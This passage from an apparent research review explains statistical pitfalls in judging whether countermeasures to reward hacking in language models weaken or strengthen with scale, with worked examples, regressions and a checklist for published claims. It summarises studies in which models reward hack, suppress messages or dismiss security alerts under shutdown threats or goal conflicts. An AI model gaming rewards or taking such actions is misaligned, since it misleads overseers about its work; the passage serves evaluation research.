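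The tasks can introduce the same bias, a problem that *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, calls circular analysis. Suppose researchers want to study a behaviour that their model never shows, so they modify the test environment until it does. They then remove one feature, such as a threat to shut the model down, and the behaviour becomes rarer. This doesn't show that the threat was especially important, because they had tuned the environment with the threat in place, and almost any change would probably have made the behaviour rarer.

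Tuning a task on only one model can bias a comparison across scale. If researchers adjust a task until their small model hacks, they inflate the small model's baseline but not the large model's. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying each modification on randomly chosen settings and models. However, they more often sampled settings they expected to cause bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that this could leave some bias.

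### Why a plot of effect against baseline misleads

Researchers often look for a pattern by plotting each model's reduction in hack rate against its baseline. But the measured baseline appears on both axes, because the reduction is the baseline minus the treated rate. If a model happens to hack more often than usual in the untreated episodes, its baseline and its reduction will both be too high. The plot will therefore slope upwards even if the countermeasure does nothing.

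The size of this false slope is easy to work out. Let *V* be the variance of the models' true baselines and *N* the variance of the sampling error in a measured baseline. For a useless countermeasure, the expected slope is

*N* / (*V* + *N*).

The false slope is close to 1 when each model has few attempts and the true baselines are similar. In Gomez's data, it is about 0.14 across all eight models, mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok have high baselines. But five of the models have measured baselines between 9% and 22%, and sampling noise around a single hack rate could produce that much variation. For those five, *V* could therefore be zero and the false slope about 1 (both computed). Their actual slope is exactly 1, because all five dropped to zero. The slope would thus be about the same whether the countermeasure eliminated hacking or did nothing, so the treated rates are needed to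 tell which happened.

One remedy is to collect two separate sets of untreated attempts, plot the hack rate from one on the horizontal axis, and use the other to calculate the reduction. The errors on the two axes are then independent, so a countermeasure with no effect gives a slope of zero on average. Another remedy is to fit a single statistical model that jointly estimates the true baselines, the true effects, and the correlation between them.

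Plotting the reduction against model size avoids the problem, since parameter counts have no sampling error. The problem returns if the researcher then adjusts for baseline by adding the measured baseline rates to the regression.

### A regression for scale trends

The usual way to test for a scale trend is a logistic regression on individual attempts with an interaction between the countermeasure and scale:

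log-odds of hacking = α + β*T* + γ*S* + δ*TS* + *u* + *wT* + *v*.

*T* is 1 with the countermeasure and 0 without it. *S* is the scale of the model, for example the base-2 logarithm of its parameter count minus the average across models. The other terms are:

- γ, the change in baseline log-odds with each doubling in size
- β, the countermeasure's effect at average size, as a log odds ratio
- δ, the change in that effect with each doubling, which is the scale trend
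- *u*, a separate intercept for each model
- *v*, a separate intercept for each task
- *w*, each model's own deviation from the expected effect of the countermeasure

If δ is 0.2, for example, the odds ratio grows by 22% with each doubling. A countermeasure with an odds ratio of 0.25 at 4 billion parameters would then have one of 0.46 at 32 billion, so its effect would weaken with scale. The researcher can add terms to the regression for discovery ability and, if they could not match it, training compute. If the countermeasure is applied during training, each run also needs its own intercept.

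The term most often missing is *w*. Without it, the regression assumes that models of the same size respond identically to the countermeasure, so it treats every difference between models as evidence about size. Suppose the countermeasure's log odds ratio varies across eight models of different sizes with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to size. At hack rates around 28%, a regression without *w* will find a "significant" scale trend about 40% of the time with 45 attempts per model and condition, and about 85% of the time with 1,000 (computed). More attempts make the problem worse because they give more precise estimates of the differences between models that are unrelated to size.

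With *w* included, the number of models limits what a study can show, however many attempts it has. A line through three models of different sizes leaves one degree of freedom, so the slope has to be at least 12.7 times its standard error to be significant. With four models the factor is 4.3, and with eight it is 2.4. A study of three sizes can therefore rule out some large trends but will almost never confirm one.

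Gomez's regression includes intercepts for models and problems but no treatment effects that vary by model. It gives a 9.2-fold reduction in the odds of hacking, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 16.8. Her counts imply that the odds fell about 2.5-fold in the two Gemini models combined and at least 15-fold in the other six. Gomez intends the analysis to generalize to other frontier models, but her interval ignores this variation, so it is too narrow as a prediction for a ninth model. Adding *w* would be difficult with these data because six models had no hacks under the countermeasure, which leaves their individual effects without a finite best estimate. A Bayesian prior would make the estimates finite, but they would depend heavily on the prior.

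Detecting a difference between two effects also takes more attempts than detecting a single effect. With a 40% baseline, about 155 attempts per condition are enough to detect a halving of the odds in one model. Distinguishing a halving of the odds in one model from a fourfold reduction in another takes about 360 attempts per condition in each model (both figures are computed), whereas Gomez had 45.

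### Three odds ratios from one experiment

Gomez analysed the same 720 episodes in three ways, and the estimated reduction in the odds was 9.2-fold, 7.0-fold or 5.6-fold depending on the method. None of these is an error. The odds ratio changes when one averages over models or tasks with different baselines, as in the earlier example of a ninefold reduction that looked like a 2.9-fold one, and the three methods average over different things:

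- The mixed-effects regression gives 9.2. This is a conditional odds ratio, which describes the change for a given model on a given problem.
- The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel method gives 7.0. It compares conditions within each model but pools the nine problems.
- Generalized estimating equations give 5.6. This is a marginal odds ratio, which describes the change in the average hack rate over all models and problems. One gets the same figure directly from the overall rates of 23.6% and 5.3% (computed).

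The gap is large because the baselines vary widely, from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Gomez's regression estimates a standard deviation of 1.13 in log-odds between models and 1.07 between problems. A standard approximation converts a conditional log odds ratio to a marginal one by dividing it by √(1 + 0.35σ²), where σ² is the sum of the two variances, here 2.42. This approximation predicts a 5.1-fold marginal reduction (computed), so variation in baselines accounts for nearly all of the gap.

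If a comparison used a conditional odds ratio from a paper on small models and a marginal one from a paper on large models, the countermeasure would seem to weaken with scale even if it worked equally well on both. Using marginal odds ratios for both can also mislead, because they depend on how much each model's hack rate varies between tasks.

The methods also differ in their uncertainty. The marginal estimate has a wide interval, from 2.1 to 14.6, because the method allows for correlation between results on the same problem and there are only nine problems. Gomez calculates that, for generalizing to new problems, the 360 episodes in each condition carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

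### When an interaction depends on the measure

A nonzero δ means that the odds ratio changes with scale, but the relative reduction may stay the same. In the earlier example, exploit use halved in both models, but the odds fell by different proportions. A logistic regression would therefore show an interaction, while a regression on the logarithm of the hack rate would not.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for the odds ratio because absolute differences are misleading. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is far larger in relative terms. On the log-odds scale, changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are all about the same size, since each roughly doubles the odds, and they consider this desirable. This is a good argument against absolute differences but a weaker one for preferring odds ratios to relative changes,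 because going from 1% to 2% or from 5% to 10% also doubles the rate. Only the last two changes distinguish the measures, and whether 33% to 50% should count as the same effect as 96% to 98% depends on how the countermeasure works.

An interaction appears on every scale if a countermeasure lowers hacking in one model and raises it in another, because the effects then have opposite signs on absolute, relative and odds-based measures. Gomez found a possible example when she also tried a short instruction not to hack, without the policy document or the reporting tool. The instruction lowered the hack rate in seven models but doubled it in Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 24.4% to 48.9%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this rise (computed), which is not strong evidence because the rise is the most extreme result among eight models.

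*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect of consistency training, which teaches a model to give answers that agree with each other, reversed with scale. Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters that had been made to reward hack, it suppressed hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it suppressed hacking in none of the runs, and hacking rose by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models carry out their hacks more coherently, which makes the behaviour more stable.

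Chance alone is unlikely to explain this result, because if each run had a 58% chance of suppression, ten independent runs would all fail about once in 6,000 tries (computed). But the ten runs used only two 70B models, Llama-3.1-70B and its instruction-tuned version, which share the same initial training. The experiment shows a reversal in these Llama models. Testing smaller Llama models trained the same way would make it clearer whether size caused the reversal.

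### Capability trends in 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of whether more capable models respond differently to changes in their environment. They studied a broader class of behaviour than reward hacking, including suppressing a message and dismissing a security alert. They varied 12 factors independently in 11 environments, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted logistic regressions. Six factors were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's. The other six included instructions and irrelevant details.

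To look for trends, they sorted the models into four groups by capability. They used measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of how long a task each model can complete, and estimated a position for models METR had not tested. They had registered their main questions in advance.

The study found no clear trend with model capability in how much the strategic factors mattered, and a check with a different capability index gave the same result. Explicit instructions to avoid misaligned actions, the closest thing in the study to a countermeasure, affected behaviour in all four groups. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a goal conflict.

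That trend depended largely on a single environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Failing to send it counts as misbehaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been reasonable. When Järviniemi and colleagues dropped this and three other ambiguous environments, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the two most capable groups.

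Another apparent trend involved the amount of irrelevant material in the environment. Adding more increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that this effect varies with model family rather than capability. Family and capability are hard to separate in their sample, because all three Llama models are in the least capable group, all three Gemini models are in the next group up, and seven of the eight Claude models are in the top two groups.

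Their regressions also assume that each factor has the same effect on every model in a group and in every environment. They describe a better approach, in which each model has its own sensitivity to each factor and that sensitivity varies between environments, but it would have required many more environments than they could build. They are therefore cautious about their findings on capability and more confident in their results for individual models.

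### Checking for a ceiling

Even on the log-odds scale, models with rates near 0% or 100% can create a false interaction. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this in a study of school mathematics in 15 languages. Models do better in languages with a lot of web text, such as English, than in languages with little, such as Marathi, and this gap is smaller in larger models. The interaction between language resources and model size is −0.265, in log-odds per standard deviation of each.

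A ceiling could produce the same pattern, because a large model that already solves nearly every problem in English can improve only in Marathi. A quarter of all combinations of model and language had an accuracy above 90%. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the strongest models:

| Models included | Number | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | −0.265 |
| Below 95% in English | 29 | −0.205 |
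| Below 90% in English | 20 | −0.188 |

They conclude that a quarter to a third of the original interaction came from the ceiling and that the rest is real. The smallest set still ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so the check did not simply remove the large models. Dropping individual combinations above 90% gave −0.245, but they warn that removing data points based on their outcome biases the estimate. The main check left only three models that they had tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, too few to estimate how reasoning affects the gap.

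The same check would work for hack rates. A researcher could exclude models whose baseline, measured on separate untreated attempts, is below 10% or above 90%, and see whether δ persists. The exclusion should not depend on the treated rates, because that would remove the models on which the countermeasure worked best.

A detector's false positives also distort effects measured in log-odds. Suppose a countermeasure cuts the odds of hacking tenfold in two models, one with a baseline hack rate of 10% and the other with 60%. If the detector catches every hack but has a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured odds fall 4.2-fold in the first model and 8.9-fold in the second.

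### One countermeasure at several sizes

The cleanest test would apply one countermeasure to several sizes of a single model family, with the same post-training and several training runs at each size. Published tests at best come close to this design. Wu and Tang use only two sizes of Qwen3, which is too few to check whether the effect follows a consistent trend with size.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a basic reward with an improved one at four sizes, on questions about images. The effects in this table are computed from its hack rates:

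| Size | Basic reward | Improved reward | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Fold reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 17.1 points | 40% | 2.2 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 16.6 points | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 4.6 points | 24% | 1.4 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 6.4 points | 35% | 1.7 |

The paper's hack rates do not support its conclusion that larger models make better use of improved rewards. By all three measures, the improved reward helped less at 8B and 32B than at 2B and 4B. But the hack rates are not good evidence of the opposite trend either. A straight line through the four log odds ratios suggests that the fold reduction shrinks by 9% with each doubling in size, but the 95% interval runs from a 37% shrinkage to a 32% growth (computed). The hack rate with the basic reward also more than halves between 2B and 32B, which is why the percentage-point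 reduction appears to shrink so much more steeply with size than the other two measures.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single model family, Qwen2.5, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on medical questions with a weak language model as grader. At each size, the share of newly credited items that were wrong rose by about 25 points. This shows that the hacking was not limited to small models, but the study does not test a countermeasure, and the larger models trained for fewer steps.

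The paper also tests a signal for when to stop training, which could serve as a countermeasure. At 7B and 14B, the signal peaked at the same step where stronger graders rated the models' answers highest. At 32B, it peaked at step 325, 75 steps before the highest-rated answers. Those came at the last step of the run, so the answers might have kept improving with more training, and the signal might have been off by more. A longer run at 32B would be needed to tell whether the signal becomes less accurate with model size.

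### Checks for a published scale claim

The checks below start with those that need only the published rates.

1. Calculate the absolute reduction, relative reduction and odds ratio for every model. If they disagree about the direction of the trend, the claim holds only for the measure that the paper chose.
2. Look up the number of attempts and hacks behind each rate, and put an interval around every 0% and 100%.
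3. Count the models, and for a training-time countermeasure the runs per model. With three or four sizes, expect to rule out only very large trends.
4. Check whether the models differ in family, post-training, tools or prompts, and whether the trend also appears within a single family.
5. Find out how the researchers chose the models and tasks. If they selected on the hack rate, they should have measured the baseline again in new attempts.
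6. Check that every model could find the exploit, and that training compute was comparable.
7. See whether the paper tests the difference between effects directly, rather than reporting a significant effect in one model and none in another.
8. Check that the regression lets the countermeasure's effect vary between models, and that all odds ratios in the comparison are of the same kind, conditional or marginal.
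9. Repeat the analysis without models near the floor or ceiling, and without any one environment or family that might be responsible for the trend.
10. Ask whether the researchers specified the trend in advance and how many others they looked for. A trend they found by searching needs confirmation in models that played no part in the search.
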